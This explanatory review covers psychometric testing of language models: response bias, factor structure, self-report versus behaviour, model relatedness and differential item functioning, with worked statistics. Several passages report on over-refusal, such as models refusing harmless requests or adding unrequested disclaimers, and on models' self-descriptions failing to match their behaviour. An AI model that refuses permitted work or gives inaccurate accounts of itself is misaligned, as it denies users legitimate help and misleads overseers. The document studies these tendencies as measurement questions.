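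Five of the 56 models gave the same number for every item, but leaving them out lowered the correlations only to between +.55 and +.74. Trouble with negation does not explain the result either, since reverse-keyed items without a negation gave almost the same correlations. Nor does general sycophancy, because some models tended to agree and others to disagree.

Among the open-weight models, bias was only weakly related to model size. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −.14 and −.25 and was not significant for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias was no larger than the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues tested only ten proprietary models on this questionnaire, in April 2026, so the figures for the whole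 panel may overstate how much bias separates the strongest current models.

The researchers then added 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking and compared the models' answers with those of 1,507 people. Some of these ask for choices between lotteries, where the equivalent of reverse keying is to label the risky option A in some problems and B in others, so that a model which always picks B does not look fond of risk. Across all 29 instruments, the larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the less consistent the models' answers looked (r = −.95, against −.41 in people). Alpha reached .85 to .96 when nearly all items were keyed the same way, but the consistency disappeared when the two kinds were balanced, and on one task alpha fell to −.52. Someone could therefore make a model look cautious or reckless by choosing which items to include.

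Reverse-keyed items can also lead to scoring errors. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) revised their earlier audit of language models that answered a Lithuanian workplace survey in place of human respondents. The earlier scoring had flipped the human answers to 13 reverse-keyed items but not the models' answers. Correcting this changed the ranking of the models but not the main conclusion that their answers could not simply replace human data.

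In the factor model, response bias is a second trait that affects every item equally. Invariance allows groups to differ in how much a trait varies, so a large bias in language models does not by itself rule out configural invariance. On a questionnaire with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, the bias cancels out of the total, which could still measure neuroticism. But Meyer and colleagues' equation assumes that there is a trait to measure, so it does not show whether the remaining 10 to 19 per cent of the variation between models has anything to do with the Big Five.

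### How many traits the answers contain

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, looked for the five traits in 244 models from 49 families. Many human items make little sense for a language model, so the team first checked whether the items in five questionnaires were suitable. The original wordings were inadequate, but items adapted for language models could reach an adequate standard. The team then gave the best questionnaire to all the models. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores. Even with items reworded to suit models, the human structure did not reappear, as four of the five traits were so highly correlated (.92 or above) that they amounted to one.

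Social desirability may explain part of this. When the researchers compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, the trained versions tended to score higher on socially desirable traits. If models differ mainly in how favourably they describe themselves, their scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness and calmness will be correlated. Meyer and colleagues' method would count this as trait variation, because a model that describes itself favourably agrees with desirable items and rejects undesirable ones. The variation they attribute to traits could therefore reflect one general tendency instead of five distinct ones.

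The human structure appears more clearly when models imitate particular people. A digital twin is a language model that receives information about a real person and answers new questions as that person would. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) compared twins with the people they imitated, using four models and varying the information each twin received from demographics alone to a full set of earlier survey answers.

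Zhang and Ma test invariance with a network instead of a factor model. Two items in the network are connected if their answers still correlate after accounting for all the other items, and a trait shows up as a cluster of closely connected items. Configural invariance means that people and twins have the same clusters. Metric invariance means that each item is also tied to its cluster equally strongly in both groups. To test metric invariance, Zhang and Ma compared the differences in the strength of these ties between people and twins with the differences that arise when respondents are assigned to the two groups at random.

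On a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, the twins from Gemma-4-31B reproduced the five human clusters whatever information they received. The twins from the other three models did so in only some conditions, and most of the remaining comparisons required removing misplaced items first. No comparison reached metric invariance. More than half of the items differed significantly in how strongly they were tied to their cluster, and the ties were often stronger among the twins. On a second questionnaire, with 60 items and 702 people, fewer than half of the items differed, but even the people's answers did not form five clean clusters. Removing items also leaves less of the trait covered, and in one comparison all the agreeableness items had to be removed.

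Zhang and Ma did not test whether the intercepts were equal. They argue that twins' answers vary much less than people's, so a test of scalar invariance would fail for reasons unrelated to meaningful differences in measurement. This argument is not quite convincing, because the factor model lets the variance of a trait differ between groups. The intercepts can be equal even if the twins differ less from one another in the trait than people do.

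Some evidence suggests that the intercepts do differ. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), models filled in answers to a survey that people had taken. Where the factor analysis converged, the human structure fitted the models' answers about as well as it fitted people's answers. But each model tended to rate particular items too high or too low, the pattern unequal intercepts would produce.

In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers had a more distinct factor structure than those of the real people it was imitating. Such results concern imitation, however. A model can reproduce the human pattern by learning from text which answers an extraverted person is likely to give, without itself being more or less extraverted than other models.

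### Stable profiles and actual behaviour

The main argument for giving these questionnaires to models is that the results are stable. Contreras recounts in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* that a model tends to return broadly the same profile each time, and that profiles differ recognisably between models. He cites a study of 18 models by Serapio-García and colleagues, in which the trait scores of the largest instruction-tuned models correlated at about .80 to .90 with established human benchmarks. Prompts that asked for a particular personality also changed the text the models then wrote.

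Response bias and memorisation, as well as personality, can produce a stable profile. Meyer and colleagues found that response biases are stable within a model, especially within one questionnaire. A model that answers 4 to every item, for example, has the most stable profile possible. Such a bias would also make two questionnaires agree with each other if most of their items were forward-keyed. On memorisation, *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested were already familiar with widely used questionnaires, including a standard Big Five inventory.

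The effect of personality prompts on later text is better evidence, because it connects the questionnaire to behaviour. But an instruction to be extraverted can change both the answers and the text, even if score differences between models without such instructions predict nothing about their behaviour. Serapio-García accepts the need for outside evidence, pointing out in Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks.

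Others object that the standard is too strict, since human questionnaires often fail it too. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, builds on an index of human values by the political scientist Welzel, who rejects strict invariance as a requirement. One analysis found that only one part of that index, on pro-choice attitudes, is equivalent across countries. This is a reasonable objection to demanding equal intercepts everywhere, but it is weaker when the traits themselves merge, as they did in Zierahn and colleagues' data, because it is then unclear what the scores measure.

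Questionnaire scores have been a poor match for models' behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately reliable when the researchers varied the items and prompts, but they did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with it.

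Human questionnaires might fail on language models only because they ask about human traits. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about language model behaviours, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Alpha was at least .93 for each. When he left out one developer's models at a time, at least 90 per cent of the items stayed with their original factor, although verbosity changed considerably without OpenAI's models. The conventional factor model still fitted poorly, with a CFI of .528, so the case for this structure depends on how well it replicates.

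Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300, and three language models rated all of them. The human and model ratings correlated at .51 on average, but the models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only .09. The human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 or more, so noise in them cannot explain the low figure. The correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was higher for verbosity, at .40, but with 25 models that estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero.

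For guardedness, the factor closest to the caution that safety evaluators care about, the correlation between models' self-ratings and people's ratings was −.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as far more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average. The gap could partly reflect the format, because models may behave differently when answering rating-scale questions than in open conversation. In the same study, the models' rankings on rating items were unrelated to their rankings on multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies.

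An evaluator who checked a questionnaire only against another language model's ratings could miss the problem and conclude that the questionnaire worked. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with language models' ratings but only at .18 with people's ratings. Contreras treats this difference as suggestive because it comes from a single test with 25 models (p = .04).

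## Who the test-takers are when models are tested

In a survey of people, each person is one respondent, and the population is the group from which the sample was drawn. With language models, researchers have to decide what counts as a respondent and what the population is. Contreras, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave each item to 25 models, 30 times each, which produced 750 sets of answers. A sample of 750 is large enough for factor analysis, but a sample of 25 is very small, so the strength of the results depends heavily on whether each set of answers or each model counts as a respondent.

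### One respondent or many

Contreras counted the 25 models as the test-takers. The main factor analysis used 15 runs per model and gave each run a weight of 1/15, so that every model counted once. If two items are unrelated across models, their correlation will fall between about −.40 and +.40 in 95 per cent of samples of 25 independent models. If the 375 runs were independent respondents, that range would shrink to about ±.10. An analyst who counted runs would therefore take a correlation of .3 as firm evidence of a shared trait, although unrelated items produce one at least that large in about one in seven samples of 25 models.

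Repeated runs still show how steady a model is. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that a model's answers were highly reliable across repeated runs. Switching between Chinese and English shifted a model's profile but left it recognisable. This supports treating the model as the respondent and the language as a test condition.

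The case is weaker for safety scores. *RefusalBench* showed that some models' refusal rates depend heavily on the system prompt. The title of *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) suggests that the same model may also score differently in a developer's chatbot than through its programming interface (API). If the evaluator wants to know how a product behaves, the respondent should be the whole system, including its standing instructions and filters.

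The right unit depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to:

| Counted as one respondent | What differs between respondents | What the results can generalise to |
|---|---|---|
| One run of a model | Random choice of words | Further runs of that model |
| A model with one persona or system prompt | Instructions | The same model under other instructions |
| A checkpoint (a saved stage of training) | Amount of training | Other stages of that training run |
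| A model | Everything its developers chose | Other models like those tested |

Sühr and colleagues' analysis of 100 personas describes how one model's answers change with the persona. Meyer and colleagues counted each of 56 models once, so their analysis describes how models differ from one another.

### Why differences between models need not describe any one model

Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. The correlation between speed and mistakes is therefore negative across people and positive within each person.

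In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Language models that did well on two benchmarks of harmful requests tended to do badly on one that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −.67 and −.77. The researchers call the underlying factor refusal strictness.

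The factor describes how the tested models differ. It does not show that making any one model stricter always makes it less helpful. Suppose one model refuses 60 per cent of harmful requests and answers 90 per cent of harmless ones, while another refuses 90 per cent and answers 60 per cent. Comparing the two shows a trade-off. But if the first model's developer then trains it to recognise harm better, both figures might rise, to 75 and 95 per cent. Finding out what happens inside a model requires changing that model and measuring it again.

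A factor analysis across models can also miss a trait that all the models have to the same degree. If they were all equally inclined to flatter users, flattery would produce no differences between them and so no factor, even if it strongly affected each model's replies.

The choice of test-takers limits what an invariance test can establish. If a questionnaire passes with models from two families, its items distinguish between models in the same way in both families. To track one model through training, an evaluator also needs evidence that the items work the same way at each stage.

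### What population the models represent

Statistical inference treats a sample as representing a larger population. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, doubts that language models form such a population. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. The set of available models also changes much faster than a human population, so a factor structure found one year may not reappear the next.

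Selective release can violate invariance. Suppose models at a given trait level have an expected benchmark score of 70, and chance varies individual scores with a standard deviation of 5. If one developer releases and reports only the models that score above 70, its reported scores at this trait level average about 74. A second developer that reports every result averages 70. The expected reported score at the same trait level then depends on the developer, so the equation for measurement invariance fails even though every prompt works identically for both. Retesting the models after release would remove this difference, provided the chance variation in the new scores is independent of that in the old ones.

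Researchers then narrow the set of models further. Kearns describes a study by Ilić and Gignac that began with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates, partly by subjective criteria. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had complete responses from 169 of their 192 models, but their factor analysis covers only the 134 that also had a valid judge score on every retained item. If the judge fails more often on an unusual style of reply, this requirement is more likely to exclude models that write in that style.

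The choice of models also sets the scale, since the zero of an IRT scale is usually set at their average ability. Adding a hundred weak models lowers that average and makes every item look harder, even though the items have not changed. Researchers can therefore compare difficulty estimates from two studies only after using anchor items to put them on one scale.

### Copies that pass for independent models

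Many models on a public leaderboard derive from the same base models. Anyone can take an open base model and fine-tune it (train it further on extra data), merge it with another, or quantise it (store its numbers less precisely to save memory). In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They warn that related models make estimates look too precise and skew the factor structure towards the dominant model families.

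For example, an evaluator wants to estimate the average refusal rate of one developer's base models. The rates vary across base models with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and fine-tuning shifts a model's rate from that of its base with a standard deviation of 3 points. The evaluator tests 20 fine-tuned copies of a single base model and treats them as 20 independent respondents.

| Sample | Spread of the scores | Standard error the evaluator reports | Actual standard error |
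|---|---|---|---|
| 20 copies of one base model | 3.0 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
| 20 models, each from a different base | 10.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The reported standard error for the copies is 3/√20, or 0.7. But all 20 share their base model's peculiarities, which averaging can't remove, so the actual standard error is √(10² + 3²/20), or 10.0. The evaluator reports a 95 per cent margin of about 1.3 points when it should be about 20.

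The general formula is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of copies and r is the share of the variance that copies of the same base have in common. Here r is 100/109, or .92, and the 20 copies are worth 1.09 independent models. A thousand copies would be worth hardly more. If the evaluator only wanted to know how fine-tuned versions of this one base model behave, however, the 20 copies would be a reasonable sample and 0.7 the right standard error.

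Copies also create false evidence of differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose seven of ten base models in one family refuse a prompt, as do four of ten in another family at the same trait level. The chi-square for that difference is 1.8, below the 3.8 required for significance. If the leaderboard holds 20 versions of each base model, and each version answers as its base model does, the counts become 140 of 200 and 80 of 200, and chi-square rises to 36.

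Relatedness among models also distorts the factor structure. If half of a sample descends from one base model and half from another, any items on which the two bases differ will correlate across the sample, and the analysis will find a factor that simply reflects ancestry. Hardy and colleagues control for relatedness explicitly in their later analyses but not in the factor analysis. There, a structure with a general ability and a separate factor for each benchmark best predicted held-out answers, although some items were still more strongly related than it could explain.

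Removing known copies does not make the remaining models independent, because developers train on overlapping text from the internet and sometimes on the output of one another's models. Counting developers therefore does not give the number of independent respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave a Lithuanian workplace survey to 37 models from all the major families and found that their simulated respondents varied little and resembled one another across models. All the models were imitating employees, which may explain part of the resemblance.

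### Whether a group is a cause or a label

Researchers often group models by name. For instance, in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) put a model in the Llama family if its name identifies it as a Llama model, regardless of who fine-tuned it. They state that a difference between families in their data does not establish a causal mechanism.

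Hardy and colleagues estimated how much such labels matter by dividing the variance in leaderboard scores among several sources. Contributor metadata, which records where a submission came from, explained about 9 per cent of the variance relevant to rankings. This was more than the type of architecture or deployment explained, but much less than the roughly 40 per cent linked to model size. The 9 per cent also reflects missing documentation, removal from the leaderboard and unrecorded differences in training, so it does not isolate the effect of who the contributors are.

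Among commercial developers, the developer's name may be an even weaker guide to a model's particular strengths. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compared developers' profiles of relative strength across task categories, then shuffled the developers at random within each category. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average similarity between two profiles was −.048 in the real data and −.051 after shuffling. Some developers did look alike (OpenAI and Anthropic were both relatively strong at following instructions). An average over all pairs can hide such clusters because similar and opposite pairs cancel, but the whole distribution of similarities also differed little from chance.

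An invariance test can group models by a label, such as their developer, even if the label isn't what causes their scores to differ. If models from one developer score lower than other models at the same trait level, the two groups' scores are not comparable. The cause matters when the evaluator wants to correct the scores or predict the next model's score. If the difference comes from a developer's refusal template, it will disappear when the developer drops the template, and a correction based on the developer's name would then introduce an error.

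### Size as a grouping variable

Size is a better candidate for a cause, because a developer can change the number of parameters while keeping much else the same. Kearns argues that size tends to be mistaken for capability in factor analyses of benchmarks. In a study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, the factor that explained the most variance correlated .70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance in scores, and size explained a quarter of the differences between models on that factor.

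These figures do not show that the factors measure only model size. A correlation of .70 leaves about half of the variance unexplained, and if larger models are more capable, even a perfect measure of capability should rise with size. In measurement invariance research, such a real difference in capability is called "impact".

The real danger is that size can make separate skills look like one. Suppose translation and arithmetic each correlate at .8 with the logarithm of size and are otherwise unrelated. Across models of all sizes the two skills will correlate at .64, and a factor analysis will probably merge them. Among models of the same size the correlation is zero. Kearns therefore proposes a model with two steps, which for a single capability one can write as

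capability = effect of size × log(size) + other influences

score = intercept + loading × capability + error

This statistical model fitted data from the Open LLM Leaderboard better than an ordinary factor model did, on indices that penalise complexity. It also removed the dominant factor, which seemed to represent the size of the language models, and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method that extracts capabilities from scores without accounting for measurement error.

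But size appears only in the first equation. This assumes that two AI models with equal capability have the same expected score whatever their size. A test of invariance across sizes has to check this assumption by adding size to the second equation, item by item, and seeing whether it predicts the score after accounting for capability. Some items must serve as anchors, since a direct effect of size on every item would look the same as an effect on capability.

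Hardy and colleagues offer some evidence that raw scores are a poor basis for comparing models of different sizes. The relation between size and raw score varied so much with architecture, contributor and other circumstances that its reliability was only .53, where 1 would mean the same slope everywhere. The relation between size and the general factor had a reliability of .97.

A sound test of measurement invariance across model sizes would use models that differ in size and as little else as possible. The developer would train them on the same data with the same architecture and safety training, and the evaluator would keep the prompts, sampling settings, length limit and judge the same. The test needs several separately trained models of each size, or the quirks of one training run will look like an effect of size. The size classes must also overlap in their levels of the trait being measured.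 If every large model is more cautious than every small one, no large model can be compared with a small one at the same level of caution, and the result rests on extrapolation. A leaderboard that compares small models from one developer with large models from another meets few of these conditions.

### Few models and many items

Surveys of people usually have far more respondents than items, and model evaluations usually have the reverse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 5,067 usable items for at most 192 models. Contreras ran a factor analysis on 240 items with 25 models, which meant estimating 28,680 correlations between items from 6,000 model averages.

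Estimates of an item's difficulty and discrimination become more precise as more models take the test. Adding items makes the estimate of a model's ability more precise, but it does not improve the item estimates in the same way, because each new item has its own difficulty and discrimination to estimate. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly varies the number of respondents from 25 to 1,000 in its simulations of item estimates, and the number of items in its simulations of ability estimates. Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) compare item estimates between groups, so they depend on the number of models in each group.

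That number is often very small. For example, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) could compare only OpenAI, with 21 models, and Anthropic, with 11, because no other named developer had enough models. For a prompt that half of the models refuse, the refusal rates of two groups this size could differ by up to about 36 percentage points by chance alone, even if all 32 models were independent.

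Discrimination is especially hard to estimate. If four models have trait levels of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and only the upper two refuse a prompt of difficulty 0, the logistic model gives this pattern a probability of .48 when the discrimination is 2. The probability rises to .99 at a discrimination of 10 and keeps approaching 1 as the discrimination grows, so there is no best-fitting value for a program to find. An item rarely separates high from low trait levels this perfectly among thousands of people, but it can easily do so by chance in a small set of models.

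In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation methods across 18,000 simulated conditions, with simulated models and items based on six widely used benchmarks. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle the volume sometimes gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

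The standard software assumes that the trait is normally distributed. A pool of models can easily depart from this, for instance by forming one cluster of small older models and another of recent large ones. Human data often depart from it too. Lee (2026) fitted 504 human datasets with and without the assumption in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* In more than half, the two estimated distributions differed by at least 10 percentage points somewhere on the trait scale. But each of those datasets had at least 500 people, enough to attempt an estimate of the distribution's actual shape, while an analyst with 11 models in a group has little choice but to assume a shape.

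### What the usual remedies repair

A regularising prior assigns low probability to extreme values, which keeps discrimination estimates from growing without limit. To measure the benefit, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models at random into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked how much of it remained in the other. On the AdvBench benchmark, the items kept 28 per cent of their discrimination without the priors and 68 per cent with them. On HarmBench, the figure rose from 38 to 76 per cent.

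The priors make the estimates more stable, but related models are still not independent. A random split can put two versions of the same base model in different halves, so part of the agreement between halves may come from the shared base model. In a test for DIF, a strong prior can also hide a real difference, because it pulls both groups' estimates towards the same value.

Zheng and Yang instead split the models into two halves, keeping each owner's models together. They choose test items using one half and score the models in the other, so no owner's models affect which items they are ranked on. They also admit at most five checkpoints per owner in each family, and only one for rankings. This reduces the pool from between 1,823 and 5,000 models per benchmark to between 204 and 673. Related models can still land in different halves, since two owners can fine-tune the same Llama model. Zheng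 and Yang's main pattern held in a further check that excluded models by lineage, as far as it could be identified from their names.

Textbook significance thresholds assume large samples of independent respondents, so analysts use a simulated null distribution instead. They generate many datasets in which the effect is absent and count how often chance produces a result as large as the one observed. To decide how many factors to keep, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the variance explained by each successive factor with the same quantity in 1,000 sets of random numbers. Three factors exceeded chance under one version of the method and two under another. Zheng and Yang compared their selected items with 1,000 random selections of the same length and similar content and difficulty, which separates the effect of choosing particular items from the effect of shortening the test.

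The simulation helps only if its datasets resemble the real one in every other respect. Random data lack the similarity among related models, so a factor that reflects shared ancestry can easily exceed what the simulation produces. To test for a difference between two families, the analyst can shuffle the family labels, but must move all fine-tuned copies of a base model together. With four base models in each family, there are 70 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value for a difference in a predicted direction cannot fall below 1/70, or about .014. With three in each, there are 20 ways and the lowest possible p-value is .05, no matter how many fine-tuned copies the leaderboard contains.

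## Test items that favour one model family

A benchmark score adds up hundreds or thousands of items, and a few of them can work differently for two model families even if the rest do not. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF). To find it, they take each item and compare the answers of test-takers from different groups who have the same level of the trait the test measures. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, applies this method to people and chatbots, but the method can also compare two model families.

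Checking whether an item favours one family requires comparing models at the same trait level, because a real difference in the trait, known as impact, also changes how often each group passes the item. Suppose 100 models from family A and 100 from family B attempt a question that, in both families, weak models pass 50 per cent of the time and strong models 80 per cent. If 80 of family A's models are strong but only 20 of family B's are, family A will have about 74 passes and family B about 56. The whole gap of 18 percentage points comes from impact, so an evaluator who deleted the item as biased would hide a real difference in ability.

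### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, write the logistic model in terms of log odds, the logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. In the reference family, the log odds are a × t + d, where t is the trait level, a the item's discrimination and d its intercept. In another family, the discrimination may differ by g and the intercept by h. At trait level t, the two families then differ by

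difference in log odds = h + g × t

If g is zero and h is not, the DIF is uniform, meaning that the log odds differ between the families by the same amount at every trait level. The harmful prompt from the first section has a discrimination of 2 and difficulties of 0.5 and 1 in the two families, so its log odds always differ by 1. The difference in probability still varies, falling from 23 percentage points at trait level 1 to about one point at trait level 3, where almost every model refuses.

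If g is not zero, the DIF is non-uniform. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0.5 in both families but a discrimination of 2 in family A and 1 in family B. At trait level −0.5, a family A model passes 12 per cent of the time and a family B model 27 per cent. At trait level 1.5, the figures are 88 and 73 per cent. The item favours family B among weak models and family A among strong ones.

For a single item, uniform differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of scalar invariance, and non-uniform DIF is a failure of metric invariance. Evaluators can therefore still use an item with uniform DIF to compare how much two families improve, at least on the log-odds scale, but they cannot use an item with non-uniform DIF this way.

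### Three tests on worked numbers

The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability, usually by total score, and compares the groups within each band. Suppose 200 models attempt one item, with these results:

| Ability band | Family A passes | Family A fails | Family B passes | Family B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Higher | 45 | 5 | 36 | 14 |

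In the lower band, the odds of passing are 4 to 1 for family A and 1 to 1 for family B, so the odds ratio is 4. In the higher band it is 3.5. The test pools the bands into one ratio:

odds ratio = sum of (A passes × B fails / band total) ÷ sum of (B passes × A fails / band total)

The upper sum is 40 × 25/100 + 45 × 14/100 = 16.3, and the lower sum is 25 × 10/100 + 36 × 5/100 = 4.3. The pooled odds ratio is 16.3/4.3 = 3.79. An item without DIF would have a ratio close to 1.

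To test whether 3.79 could be due to chance, the analyst works out how many passes family A should have if the item worked the same way in both families. Half of the models in each band belong to family A, so it should have 32.5 of the 65 passes in the lower band and 40.5 of the 81 in the higher band. It has 40 and 45, which is 12 more than expected overall. The chi-square is 13.7, far above the 3.8 required for significance.

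Educational testers usually multiply the natural logarithm of the ratio by −2.35 to put it on the delta scale, which here gives −3.13. Under the rules in Maeda and Lu's *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), a negative value favours the reference group, here family A. An absolute value below 1 is negligible, and one of at least 1.5 that is also significantly greater than 1 is large. The item in the example has a standard error of about 0.83, so its DIF is large. Such items are rare in well-made school tests. Among the 42,176 items from US state assessments that Maeda and Lu analysed, about 1.2 per cent reached 1.5 in either direction when they compared girls with boys. The item writers had already tried to avoid content that favours one group, which AI benchmark designers have seldom had reason to do for model families.

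These significance levels assume 200 independent models, so the true false-positive rate is higher than stated if many of the 200 are fine-tuned copies of a few base models. Even with independent models, a test at the 5 per cent level would flag about 700 items on a 14,000-item benchmark if none had DIF.

The Mantel-Haenszel ratio can miss non-uniform DIF, because opposite differences in different bands can cancel. Suppose family A passes 20 of 50 times in the lower band and 40 of 50 in the higher, while family B passes 30 of 50 in both. The ratio's numerator and denominator are then both 12, so the pooled ratio is exactly 1, even though the item separates weak from strong models only in family A.

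Logistic regression can detect this pattern. The analyst fits

log odds of passing = b0 + b1 × score + b2 × family + b3 × score × family

where family is 1 for A and 0 for B. If b3 is zero, b2 measures uniform DIF. If b3 differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform. With the lower band coded as 0 and the higher as 1, the data in the table give b2 = 1.39 and b3 = −0.13. The standard error of b3 is 0.73, so there is no sign of non-uniform DIF. In the example where the differences cancel, b3 is 1.79 with a standard error of 0.61, which is clearly significant.

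The third test uses IRT to match models on the estimated trait instead of the raw score. The analyst fits the responses of both families twice, once with the item's difficulty and discrimination equal across families and once with both free to differ. In each fit, a set of anchor items has the same parameters in both families, and family B's trait mean and variance are free, which separates impact from DIF. If the item has no DIF, twice the gain in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so a value above 5.99 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

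Matching on the trait avoids a problem with matching on raw scores. Two models from different families with the same total score can differ in their expected trait level, as Sočan's example showed, because part of the score is noise. If family A is stronger on average, its models will tend to be slightly stronger than family B models with the same score, so an item without DIF can appear to favour them. Wallin and Huang note that this does not happen if all items have the same discrimination and none has DIF, because the total score then holds all the information about the trait. The error is also small on benchmarks with thousands of items, where total scores are precise.

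The IRT test compares item estimates, which Jiang and colleagues found can be unreliable when few language models are tested. It also assumes a particular shape for the response curve. Wallin and Huang cite work showing that assuming a symmetric curve, such as the logistic, can produce artificial DIF when an item's true curve is asymmetric.

### Matching on a score that contains the suspect items

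All three tests need a way to tell which models are equally able, and usually the only evidence is the models' scores on the other items in the same benchmark. If many of those items favour family A, its models score higher than their ability warrants. The analyst then matches them with family B models that are more able, and items that work alike in both families will appear to favour family B. Leaving the studied item out of the matching score doesn't solve this, because the remaining items may have DIF too.

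Wallin and Huang illustrate the problem with five items of equal discrimination. On the correct scale, the first three have no DIF, and the log odds on the last two are 0.6 and 0.8 higher in one group, here family B. Suppose an analyst wrongly uses item 5 as the anchor:

| Scale | Items 1 to 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Change in family B's estimated mean ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | none |
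| Item 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

The two rows predict identical responses, so collecting more data cannot show which is correct. In the lower row, family B looks more able than it is, and the three sound items appear to be biased against it. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) describes the same ambiguity. An analyst can resolve it if they know in advance that at least one item is free of DIF, or if they assume that many items are and use a suitable estimation method.

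Only comparisons between items avoid this ambiguity. Items 1 and 5 differ by 0.8 in both rows, which shows that they function differently relative to each other, but not which of them has DIF.

Purification is an attempt to find sound anchors from the data. The analyst starts with all items, removes those that show DIF, recomputes the scale from the rest and repeats until the set stops changing. As a simplified example, suppose the analyst sets the scale so that the average DIF of the current anchors is zero, which is roughly what matching on a total score does, and removes any item whose estimate is more than 0.4 from zero:

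| Round | Current anchors | Items 1 to 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Items 1 to 5 | −0.28 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 2 | Items 1 to 4 | −0.15 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 3 | Items 1 to 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Item 5 drops out after round 1 and item 4 after round 2, and round 3 recovers the correct values.

Now suppose that only items 1 and 2 are sound and the other three each favour family B by 0.8. In round 1, the sound items have estimates of −0.48 and the biased ones 0.32, so the analyst removes the sound items. In round 2, the three biased items have estimates of zero, so the procedure stops and wrongly keeps them as anchors. Wallin and Huang warn that convergence doesn't show that the anchors are invariant. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) makes a similar point about penalised estimation, which shrinks small DIF effects to zero instead of removing items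 in rounds, but also assumes that many items are free of DIF.

Purification therefore works when DIF affects a minority of items, or when items that favour different groups roughly balance. Like the methods for factor models, it can't detect a bias that most items share. In that case, the evaluator has to choose anchors using evidence other than the scores.

### How DIF affects close rankings

Zheng and Yang tested whether differential item functioning (DIF) between model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) changes how models rank. They used recorded answers to five capability benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), MMLU-Pro (a harder version), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

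As the previous section described, they split the models by owner, used one half to choose items, and scored the other half on those items. They first estimated each model's abilities without using family names. Then they estimated how far each family's log odds on an item departed from what those abilities predicted. An item's DIF was the difference between the departures for the family it favoured most and the family it favoured least.

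After three rounds of purification, they kept the half of the items with the least DIF, selecting separately within each subject and difficulty level. They weighted the remaining items so that the shortened benchmark had the same mix as the full one. Then they swapped the two halves and repeated the procedure.

The overall rankings barely changed. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was between .900 and .948. Only 2.5 to 4.2 per cent of pairs of models from different families swapped places.

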